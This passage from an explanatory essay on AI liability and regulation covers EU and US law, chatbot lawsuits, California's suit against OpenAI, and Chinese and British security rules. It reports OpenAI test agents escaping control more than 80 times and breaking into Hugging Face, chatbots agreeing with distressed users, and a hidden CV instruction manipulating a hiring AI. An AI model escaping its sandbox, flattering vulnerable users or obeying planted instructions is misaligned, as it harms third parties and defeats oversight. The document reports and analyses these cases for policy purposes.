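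The directive does much less about financial loss. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of data not used for work. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position cannot.

Suppose an app that identifies wild mushrooms from photographs labels a death cap edible, and a man in Lyon eats it and needs a new liver. He has to prove that the app was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. He has his photograph and the app's answer, but the company has the test results. If his evidence makes the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose what it has, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume that the app was defective in any of these situations:

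- The company does not disclose the evidence.
- The man shows that the app breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the technology is so complex that the claimant would still face excessive difficulty proving a defect or the causal link, he only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

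The presumption based on a breached safety requirement will help few people harmed by AI at first, because most of the requirements in the AI Act and the CRA do not apply yet.

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the product went on sale. Under the new directive, it is still liable if the defect comes from an update it controls, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. An update that substantially changes an older product also brings that product under the new rules, so a chatbot launched in 2024 will soon come under them if its developer keeps replacing the model.

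It is less clear whether bad advice from a chatbot counts as a defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed it had a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice and not in the paper. The new directive's preamble also excludes information. The mushroom app should still be covered, since recognising mushrooms is the function it failed to perform. A general chatbot that gives the same wrong answer in prose looks more like the newspaper, but its software produces the answer, while the newspaper only printed the columnist's words. A court therefore has good reason to treat the two differently.

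The directive also leaves out careless users of AI, such as a hospital that relies on a diagnostic system it has set up badly. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, according to the IAPP analysis. The proposal would have helped claimants prove negligence by presuming causation in some cases and giving them better access to evidence. A patient who sues the hospital must rely on national law, which varies by member state.

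### Is a chatbot a product or a service?

A US federal appeals court decided a very similar mushroom case in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability law covers physical objects and not the ideas in a book. It said aeronautical charts were different, since other courts had treated them as products because pilots use them as tools, and it suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product.

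Whether AI is a product or a service matters because strict liability, which does not require negligence, generally applies only to products. Sharkey traces the exception for services to judges' reluctance to hold doctors, architects and accountants liable without negligence. One California court defined a service as "no more than direct human action or human performance", a definition that does not fit a chatbot well. Sharkey wants courts to ask whether the thing exposes society to grave and widespread harm, rather than rely on such definitions. In her view, AI's scale is reason enough to call it a product.

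The best-known ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. The judge treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for her claims about the ideas in its conversations. The judge also declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

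Design is harder to separate from ideas than the ruling suggests. A missing age check is plainly part of the design. A chatbot's tendency to agree with a distressed user is also a design choice, because it results from how the developer trained the model, but the user encounters it only as words. If courts treat all of a model's output as ideas, they will exclude the harm at issue in most of these lawsuits.

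In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California state court, the parents of Adam Raine claim strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. They also claim negligence on both grounds, so they can still win if the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California's state courts in November 2025, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). In one suit, the plaintiffs also argue that ChatGPT effectively practises psychotherapy without a licence. McGuireWoods described the theories in these cases as untested.

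Plaintiffs often focus more on the company's conduct than on the product. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2026) alleges that Altman overruled the safety team and compressed months of testing for GPT-4o into one week. That allegation would support a negligence claim even if a court held that GPT-4o was a service rather than a product.

A company's knowledge matters even more when the injured person never used the chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit by a woman whose stalker used ChatGPT. She says she reported him and that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. He was later arrested on charges that included bomb threats. If she proves that exchange, OpenAI could hardly argue that it could not have foreseen the danger.

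Ryan Calo, a Washington law professor, doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* quotes his view that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. That comparison is only mildly encouraging, because software makers have seldom paid for the harm their products cause. But the chatbot cases involve deaths and injuries, so the rule against recovering purely financial losses does not block them.

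Injured people may not need to explain how a model works to show fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone. The same inference should work for a chatbot that encourages a child to harm himself. It is less helpful where a mistake does not prove carelessness, as with a wrong answer to a difficult medical question.

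The lawsuits may already have changed some products. Character Technologies stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. Both companies were also under pressure from legislators and the press, so it is hard to say how much the fear of damages contributed.

### Fines and withdrawal

Regulators can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. In Europe they can impose very large fines and order a product off the market. The percentages below are of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and for large companies the higher of the two figures applies.

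| Law | Maximum penalty | Who seeks or imposes it | Who can order a fix or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practices | €35 million or 7% | National authorities | Market surveillance authorities |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | National authorities | Market surveillance authorities |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | European Commission | European Commission |
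| CRA | €15 million or 2.5% | National authorities | Market surveillance authorities; the Commission in exceptional cases |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General, through a court | Nobody under this law |
| California Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | Attorney General and some local prosecutors, through a court | A court |

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million for breaching the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models and up to €500 million under the CRA. It would have to violate SB 53 hundreds of times to face a comparable penalty.

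Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours since September 2026, but the CRA's article on fines and other penalties, read literally, applies only from December 2027. Until then, a company that misses the deadline faces little risk of punishment under the CRA itself.

For a general-purpose model, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Restriction will often be more sensible. If a hosted model turns out to be unusually good at hacking, the developer could limit that ability to vetted customers and keep the model running for the hospitals and schools that depend on it. Withdrawal would cut off everyone, as the Commerce Department's June directive did in practice.

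Recalls have a clear advantage over lawsuits because a regulator can act on a danger before anyone has suffered a loss. In July 2015 two researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the internet, with a journalist at the wheel. Within days, Fiat Chrysler announced a recall of 1.4 million vehicles, supervised by the federal car safety regulator. Owners also sued, arguing that they had overpaid for insecure cars. Federal courts eventually dismissed their case because nobody had hacked the cars outside a research test and the owners could not show that they had lost money.

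No American regulator has that kind of authority over AI models in general. California's SB 1047 would have come closer, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The bill would have let the Attorney General ask a court to order a violation stopped. If a violation caused serious harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying weakened the later bill, SB 53, which lost its liability provisions.

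The remaining penalties may not deter a developer that expects to earn far more from a model than it would pay in fines. In an early dispute, a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI could face millions of dollars in fines, and that the company said it was confident it had complied.

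### California v. OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, under laws much older than SB 53. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, but not SB 53. Pho reported that state officials thought the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 also would not have let a judge order any changes at OpenAI.

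Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He describes the attack as one of many. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the agents' targets included foreign government databases with sensitive health information. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with public material, redacted messages and "self-serving blog posts".

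A public nuisance is something that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community, such as a factory that fouls a river. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. The state does not need an injured victim, which suits a case where the known damage fell on a few companies.

California courts have accepted nuisance claims about products before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was poisonous, and they later agreed to pay $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it did not want nuisance law to replace product liability. OpenAI could also argue that it has since strengthened its sandboxes, so there is no continuing nuisance to stop. The count of more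 than 80 incidents makes that argument harder, and much will depend on how serious and how recent they were.

The deception claim is probably the easier one to prove. OpenAI told the public that it tested its models in secure environments under close monitoring, and Bonta says this was misleading. A court can compare those statements with what OpenAI's staff knew at the time, without deciding whether a model is a product or whether anyone intended the break-in. The state also doesn't have to show that a particular customer relied on the statements.

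The maximum of $2,500 per violation can also add up to a large penalty. Johnson & Johnson had to pay California $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants because the courts counted each of more than 200,000 misleading communications as a violation. The penalty against OpenAI could therefore depend more on how many people saw its safety promises than on how much damage its agents did.

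Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) also mentions monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists only an end to the nuisance, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. If Bonta wins on those terms, Hugging Face would not automatically receive anything.

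The court order would probably matter more than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to keep its test machines off the internet and to stop a run when agents escape. A security agency would write similar rules, but the judge's order would bind only OpenAI, and the judge would have to settle the technical details.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab." He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards. OpenAI can fairly complain about the state's choice of whom to sue, but the fact that other laboratories have the same problem is a weak defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Although hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the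 time, Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

Bonta described the case in product-law terms. He told reporters that companies must not build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards, "whether it's a car or a toy". But the title page of his complaint lists no product liability claim, which makes sense because the main model in the July attack was a prototype that OpenAI had not sold to anyone.

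Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT, which is already on sale. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, four of the state's ten claims allege unfair or deceptive business conduct. Florida also brings two product liability claims, two negligence claims, and one claim each for public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages and the return of profits, according to PPC Land (2026). In the complaint, the state's Attorney General also seeks to hold Altman personally liable, which could affect incentives more than a fine that OpenAI's shareholders would ultimately pay.

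At least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT by the time California filed its case, according to Boone. British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to report violent activity by a user who later committed a mass school shooting (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). These governments are using general laws because they have few more specific ones. As long as that continues, different courts may give OpenAI different orders about the same model.

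### Liability or prescribed standards?

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective designs and missing warnings. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive that right. Injured people, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general could all sue. The bill would settle whether a chatbot is a product, but a claimant would still have to prove harm.

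The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined in November 2026, would require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to disclose their use of AI to do research autonomously. Developers who violate these requirements would pay civil penalties.

*House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December at which witnesses argued over the two approaches. Morgan Plummer of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation called for mandatory testing of dangerous cyber capabilities before release, incident reports and access for independent evaluators. Neil Chilson of the nonprofit Abundance Institute wanted Congress to "put our existing laws to work". He traced the agents' break-ins to the people who designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and started the runs. He said the law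 can require those people to take reasonable care and hold them responsible when they don't.

Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, worried that a regulation that takes two or three years to write would be out of date by the time it took effect. The AI Act's delayed duties for high-risk systems partly support this concern. Liability adapts more easily, because a court can ask what a careful developer would have done with the tools available at the time. Sharkey adds that lawsuits reveal information about dangers that regulators did not know to look for. Lawyers for an injured person can obtain test results and internal messages, and regulators can then use what they find to write better rules.

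The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in 1984. Liability works better when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, which is true of AI developers. It also saves the cost of supervising companies that never harm anyone. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

The limit on what a company can pay matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only its assets, so its expected liability is $10 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $50 million on a precaution that removed the risk, although this would prevent expected harm of twenty times that amount. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap between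 liability and harm, but no insurer could cover a trillion dollars.

Victims are also unlikely to sue if they cannot trace the harm to a developer. Someone whose bank details were stolen with the help of a leaked model may never learn which model it was. In the chatbot cases, the conversations are usually saved on a phone, the developer is known, and it can afford to pay. Those families are therefore much more likely to win compensation through liability claims than the victims of a stolen model.

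Prescribed security standards also have a weakness, since a company may do only what they require. Nearly all the measures that would have stopped the July break-in were already standard advice. A binding rule would have given OpenAI a stronger reason to follow that advice, but only for the precautions its drafters had thought to include.

Chilson and Plummer disagree less than they appeared to at the hearing. A court that applies Chilson's reasonable care test has to decide what careful developers do, and Axios notes that norms for AI safety practices are still emerging. A published standard would give judges a benchmark for a developer's conduct. In most American negligence cases, breaking a safety rule counts heavily against a company, but following it does not guarantee a win.

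Developers may want more protection than that in return for accepting federal rules. Makers of high-risk medical devices already have it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that most product liability claims under state law cannot proceed if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the device after a full review of its safety and effectiveness. Devices that pass only a quicker review, for substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, do not get the same protection.

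Sharkey would allow a lawsuit to proceed when it raises a risk the regulator did not consider, according to The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*. Her proposal concerns medical products, but it would suit AI particularly well because reviewers test models for few dangers. A developer whose model had passed a federal hacking test could rely on that result if a bank sued over a cyberattack, but not if parents sued after their child had spent months confiding in the model.

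## Can one regime do both jobs?

The EU has linked its product and security laws at a few points. China regulates AI mainly through its security authorities, and the United Kingdom has a security code for AI but no general law on AI safety. Experience in these places, and with cars and medical devices, suggests that security and product regulators can share reports and engineers fairly easily, but that sharing one legal test is much harder.

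### A shortcut between two EU laws

*Understanding the regulatory approach of the Cyber Resilience Act* lists three choices that define the CRA: its product safety approach, its focus on risk, and its coverage of all kinds of connected products. Because the CRA is a product law about security, it overlaps with other product laws that require security, including the AI Act. Article 12 of the CRA deals with that overlap.

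Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and employers install it on their own computers. It is a high-risk AI system because employers use it for hiring, and it falls under the CRA because it connects to a network. Article 12 spares the company from proving the program's security twice. The law treats the program as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement on three conditions, which the European Union's text sets out:

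- The program meets the CRA's security requirements for products.
- The company's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet the CRA's requirements too.
- The company shows in its EU declaration of conformity, the document in which a manufacturer states that its product complies, that the program is as well protected as the AI Act requires.

The condition about the declaration keeps the shortcut from lowering the standard. A program can have strong passwords and encrypted files and still rank an applicant first because he hid an instruction to do so in white text in his CV. Under the CRA's preamble, the company's risk assessment should therefore cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. *Recital 77* of the AI Act contains a matching passage.

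The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the CRA spells out in technical terms what the AI Act's open-ended term "cybersecurity" means, but leaves accuracy and robustness under the AI Act. A company must still meet most of the AI Act's requirements separately.

| What the AI Act requires of the hiring program | Does meeting the CRA's requirements count? |
|---|---|
| Resistance to people who try to tamper with it | Yes, on the three conditions |
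| Accuracy, such as ranking qualified applicants above unqualified ones | No |
| Robustness, such as coping with a CV in an unusual format | No |
| Suitable training data, including checks for bias | No |
| Human oversight, so that a recruiter can overrule the ranking | No |

The AI Act's conformity assessment normally also covers the CRA's security requirements. If an outside body has to check the AI system, it can also check the system's security, provided it has shown that it meets the CRA's standards for such bodies.

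An exception applies to products that the CRA classes as important or critical, such as the gateways that connect smart electricity meters to a network. Even if the AI Act would let the manufacturer assess such a product itself, the product's security must still go through the CRA's stricter procedure. An outside body might then check the gateway's security while the manufacturer checks its AI against the AI Act's other requirements.

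Article 12 of the CRA applies from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. That is nine days after the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin. Under Article 12, compliance with the CRA can count towards compliance with the AI Act, but not the reverse. The article does not help developers of general-purpose models, whose security duty is in a different article, or companies whose software runs only on their own servers. The maker of an AI system that reads X-rays cannot use it either, because the CRA excludes medical devices, as it does cars, which have their own rules.

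Orrick notes that certificates issued under other product laws do not automatically satisfy the CRA either, and that the Commission may publish guidance on how the CRA fits with the AI Act. Article 12 is sensible mainly because it merges only the one requirement that the two laws share.

### One portal, several deadlines

Companies also complain about having to report the same event several times. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single EU portal for incident reports, which ENISA would run. The proposal is part of a wider Digital Omnibus on data and privacy, separate from the regulation that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

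Taylor Wessing's *The digital omnibus and incident reporting* sums up the idea as "report once, share many" and lists six laws that the portal would cover. They include NIS2, the CRA and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but not the AI Act. *Regulatory Simplification*, by the telecoms company Telefónica, also points out that the proposal leaves out AI incidents. The Dublin company in the earlier example would use the portal to report that intruders had changed the assistant's settings, but it would still have to report the user's lung damage separately to the AI Office.

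The portal would give companies one place to send reports, but they would still have to work out under each law whether to report an event and by when. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, organisations under NIS2 would keep the same reporting triggers, contents and deadlines, and the portal would forward their reports to the national authorities. The Commission also proposed extending the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours, so it would no longer match the 72-hour deadlines in NIS2 and the CRA.

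The differences exist because a data protection authority wants to know whether a breach exposes people's private lives, while a CSIRT wants to know whether the attack will spread. A stolen laptop with 50 patients' records could matter a lot to the data protection authority and very little to the CSIRT. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE wanted the AI Act included, and argued in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) that simplification "cannot stop at the portal".

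Governments objected for other reasons. In the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden warned that a central store of incident reports from 27 countries would be a serious security risk if ENISA failed to protect it. They also argued that most organisations operate in one country or a few, and that victims trust their national CSIRT because it helps them recover as well as taking their report. They wanted ENISA to run a website that tells companies where to report, while governments aligned deadlines, forms and definitions. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* says more than a dozen member states backed a compromise with such an information point.

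The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position replaces the EU portal with one entry point in each country and an EU information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it also includes provisions towards a harmonised framework for notifications. Parliament has not yet agreed its own position. In December, the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's talks had paused because of a split in its largest group, the EPP.

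The security worry is reasonable, but under the member states' version a company that operates in twenty countries loses much of the benefit. A more modest link between the two kinds of regulator already exists. The CRA's preamble says that a CSIRT should inform the market surveillance authority in its country about the vulnerabilities and incidents that manufacturers report. A product regulator can then learn of a security flaw without the manufacturer reporting it twice.

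### Pacemakers and cars

Medical devices show why it can help to have one body weigh both kinds of risk. In August 2017 the FDA approved a software update for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers. Researchers had found that an attacker close to a patient could reprogram the device by radio, though nobody was known to have done so. The update took about three minutes in a clinic. Based on earlier updates, Abbott estimated a 0.003% chance that the update would make a pacemaker stop working altogether, or about 14 failures if every patient had it.

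An agency concerned only with attackers would want every pacemaker updated, while one that counted only injuries would find none from hacking and perhaps 14 from the update. The FDA was responsible for both risks, so it could compare them. It advised patients to discuss the update with their doctors and recommended against replacing the devices as a precaution. AI developers face a similar choice when a classifier that stops jailbreaks also blocks a nurse's question about an overdose.

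The FDA's records suggest that a product regulator may not notice attacks well. In 2012 Daniel Kramer, Kevin Fu and colleagues reviewed 1,845 recalls and searched the FDA's databases of recalls and adverse events for security problems. They found only one event specifically related to security or privacy, which conflicted sharply with the records of individual healthcare providers. A reporting system built around injured patients is likely to miss malware. If malware freezes a hospital monitor, a nurse will probably restart it and never learn the cause.

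Congress later gave the FDA more power over security. Since March 2023, makers of new connected devices have had to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. Even with these powers, the FDA still depends on a security agency, CISA, for knowledge of attacks. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the two agencies' agreement on working together was five years old and needed updating.

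Car regulators went further. Under a United Nations regulation that has covered nearly all new cars in the EU since July 2024, an authority that approves a car's brakes must also confirm that the manufacturer manages cyber risks properly. The manufacturer must report at least once a year on its monitoring of attacks. Porsche stopped selling the petrol versions of its Macan and 718 models in the EU in 2024 because their older electronics did not meet the rules and the company did not think a redesign was worthwhile.

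Security advice on its own rarely has that effect. Manufacturers had to follow these rules because they cannot sell a car without approval. The drawback was that customers could no longer buy some car models that nobody was known to have attacked. An annual report would also be too slow for AI, since a developer may replace its model several times in a year.

In 2017 Éireann Leverett, Richard Clayton and Ross Anderson studied vehicles, medical devices and electricity systems for the European Commission. They concluded that regulators who had considered only safety would also have to consider security, and recommended a shared EU body of engineers to support those regulators. Medical regulators, who have the clinical expertise, would still make the decisions about pacemakers.

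### China's security law

China's Cybersecurity Law did not mention AI until amendments added Article 20 on 1 January 2026. Under Article 20, as translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, the state "shall support" basic AI research and key technologies such as algorithms, and promote training data and computing power. The state must also improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. Another paragraph supports using AI in cybersecurity.

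These duties fall on the state, and most concern development more than safety. Article 20 does not require developers to test models, report failures or compensate anyone. The law firm Covington & Burling says on its blog, Inside Privacy, that the article contains no implementing mechanisms, but it expects more specific rules or standards to follow.

Other amendments do bind companies. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that the maximum fine for critical infrastructure operators that neglect their security duties rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). The law also now covers any conduct abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, whereas before it covered only attacks on critical infrastructure.

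The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, oversees both cybersecurity and online content. Its incident reporting rules, in force since 1 November 2025, set shorter deadlines than the EU's. A company that runs a network in China must report a "relatively major" incident within four hours of discovering it, send a full report within 72 hours, and submit an analysis within 30 days of resolving it. Inside Privacy's examples are a leak of a million people's personal information and an incident that causes direct losses above 5 million yuan. A company that reports promptly may face a lighter penalty or none.

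A single deadline and a single authority make the system easy to follow, but those examples describe damage to data and money. A chatbot that tells a family a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat leaks no data and causes no large financial loss.

Separate 2023 measures on generative AI, also led by the CAC, govern Chinese chatbots most directly. Companies whose public chatbots could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a national standard that took effect in November 2025, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering risks that range from discrimination to violations of "core socialist values", and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Although the standard presents this as a security test, it measures average performance, as a product regulator would, and an attacker could still look for questions that produce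 unacceptable answers.

China's cybersecurity standards committee takes a broader view in its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, updated in September 2025. The framework lists loss of human control, misuse, bias and technical flaws among the risks of AI. It is guidance and carries no penalties of its own, but more binding rules may follow. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*.

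None of this does much for an injured user, who has to rely on ordinary civil law. In a recent case at the Hangzhou Internet Court, a chatbot gave a man false information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. He sued the company behind the chatbot and lost. The court treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so he had to show that the company was at fault.

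China's cybersecurity law also restricts speech. In Geopolitechs' translation, a new article places cybersecurity work under the Communist Party's leadership. A company that fails to remove banned information can be fined up to 10 million yuan if the consequences are particularly severe, the same maximum as for a security failure that disables the main functions of critical infrastructure. Authorities can also fine people up to 1 million yuan in serious cases for publishing vulnerabilities in breach of the rules, which could discourage the outside testers that AI developers need.

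The choice of security law is only partly to blame for this. China censored the internet long before it regulated AI, and its government could have put the same content rules in a product statute. But "security" sets few limits on what a regulator may control. Aregulator ordering a product recall must usually identify how the product could hurt someone, whereas a national security authority can treat a poem as a threat. Western governments that want security agencies to oversee AI could reduce this danger by listing the harms those agencies may consider.

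### Britain's separate tracks

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Its thirteen principles range from staff training on AI threats to secure disposal of old data and models. The code is voluntary and does not cover wider questions of AI safety, such as whether a model gives biased or dangerous answers.

The two jobs overlap somewhat. One principle requires developers to design systems so that people can take responsibility for them, and another requires them to monitor a system's behaviour. A company that logs an agent's actions to detect intruders will also have a record if the agent misbehaves on its own.

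The code has had more influence than one would expect of a voluntary code. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. A hospital in Spain can now bind an AI supplier to the standard by contract, without a new law. But the hospital would have to write its own clauses about wrong diagnoses.

Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. As introduced, it extends existing security duties to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, and requires a first incident report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. The bill covers an AI developer if it runs that sort of infrastructure, whatever its models do. It would help if criminals shut down the data centre behind a medical chatbot, but not if the chatbot stayed online and recommended the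 wrong dose.

Britain has also given a security job to a product regulator. Since April 2024, the Office for Product Safety and Standards has enforced security rules for connected consumer devices, including a ban on easily guessed default passwords. Inspectors need little knowledge of foreign intelligence services to check a device's default password. Britain therefore has workable security rules for networks and consumer devices, but the AI Security Institute, which knows the most about dangerous models, cannot order a developer to change a model.

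### What a merger would gain and lose

The best argument for a single regime is that a company often cannot tell an attack from an accident when it has to report a failure. One report to one office would get the warning out before anyone had determined the cause. It would also stop a company from choosing the label with lighter duties, for example by calling a break-in a software fault.

Few people can both test a frontier model and judge the security of the machines it runs on, and most of them could earn far more at an AI company. If the EU's 27 member states each wanted ten such people for a product authority and ten for a security agency, they would need 540 in total. A shared team could be much smaller, and its members would see both attacks and accidents.

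But a merged agency would have to decide what to work on first. If it received 10,000 reports of break-ins and 200 reports of harmful medical advice in a month, staff who had to warn other companies within hours would naturally start with the break-ins, and the medical reports might wait for weeks. A separate product regulator would have no break-ins to handle first.

The two kinds of regulator also need different evidence. With a single pass mark, a model that is very hard to jailbreak could pass despite its bias against older applicants. Article 12 of the CRA avoids this by leaving accuracy and bias to the AI Act, and any broader merger would also need to assess them separately from cybersecurity.

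Another reason to keep two authorities is that a single official would have to both keep unfixed flaws secret and warn the public about dangerous products. In doubtful cases, that official would be tempted to choose secrecy, because it is easier to blame someone for a leak that helps an attacker than for a late warning.

Keeping two authorities has drawbacks. Companies pay lawyers to work out which deadlines apply, and the authorities can give contradictory orders. After the pacemaker flaw, for instance, a security agency could have demanded an immediate update while a product regulator told clinics to wait. Some failures will also fall under neither authority, which may be the case in the EU when a faulty update makes an assistant dangerous but nobody has been hurt yet.

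Most of these problems come from poor coordination, and governments can reduce them without a merger. They could adopt one short form for first-day incident reports, with the same deadline under every law and no requirement to state a cause. Whichever office received the form would immediately pass it to the other. A shared team of engineers could advise both authorities, but the product regulator would decide whether to recall a model and the security agency would decide when to publish details of an attack. If their orders conflicted, the law would need to specify whose prevailed. For a pacemaker or a medical chatbot, that should normally be the product regulator, because it is accountable for harm to patients from the repair as well as from the flaw.
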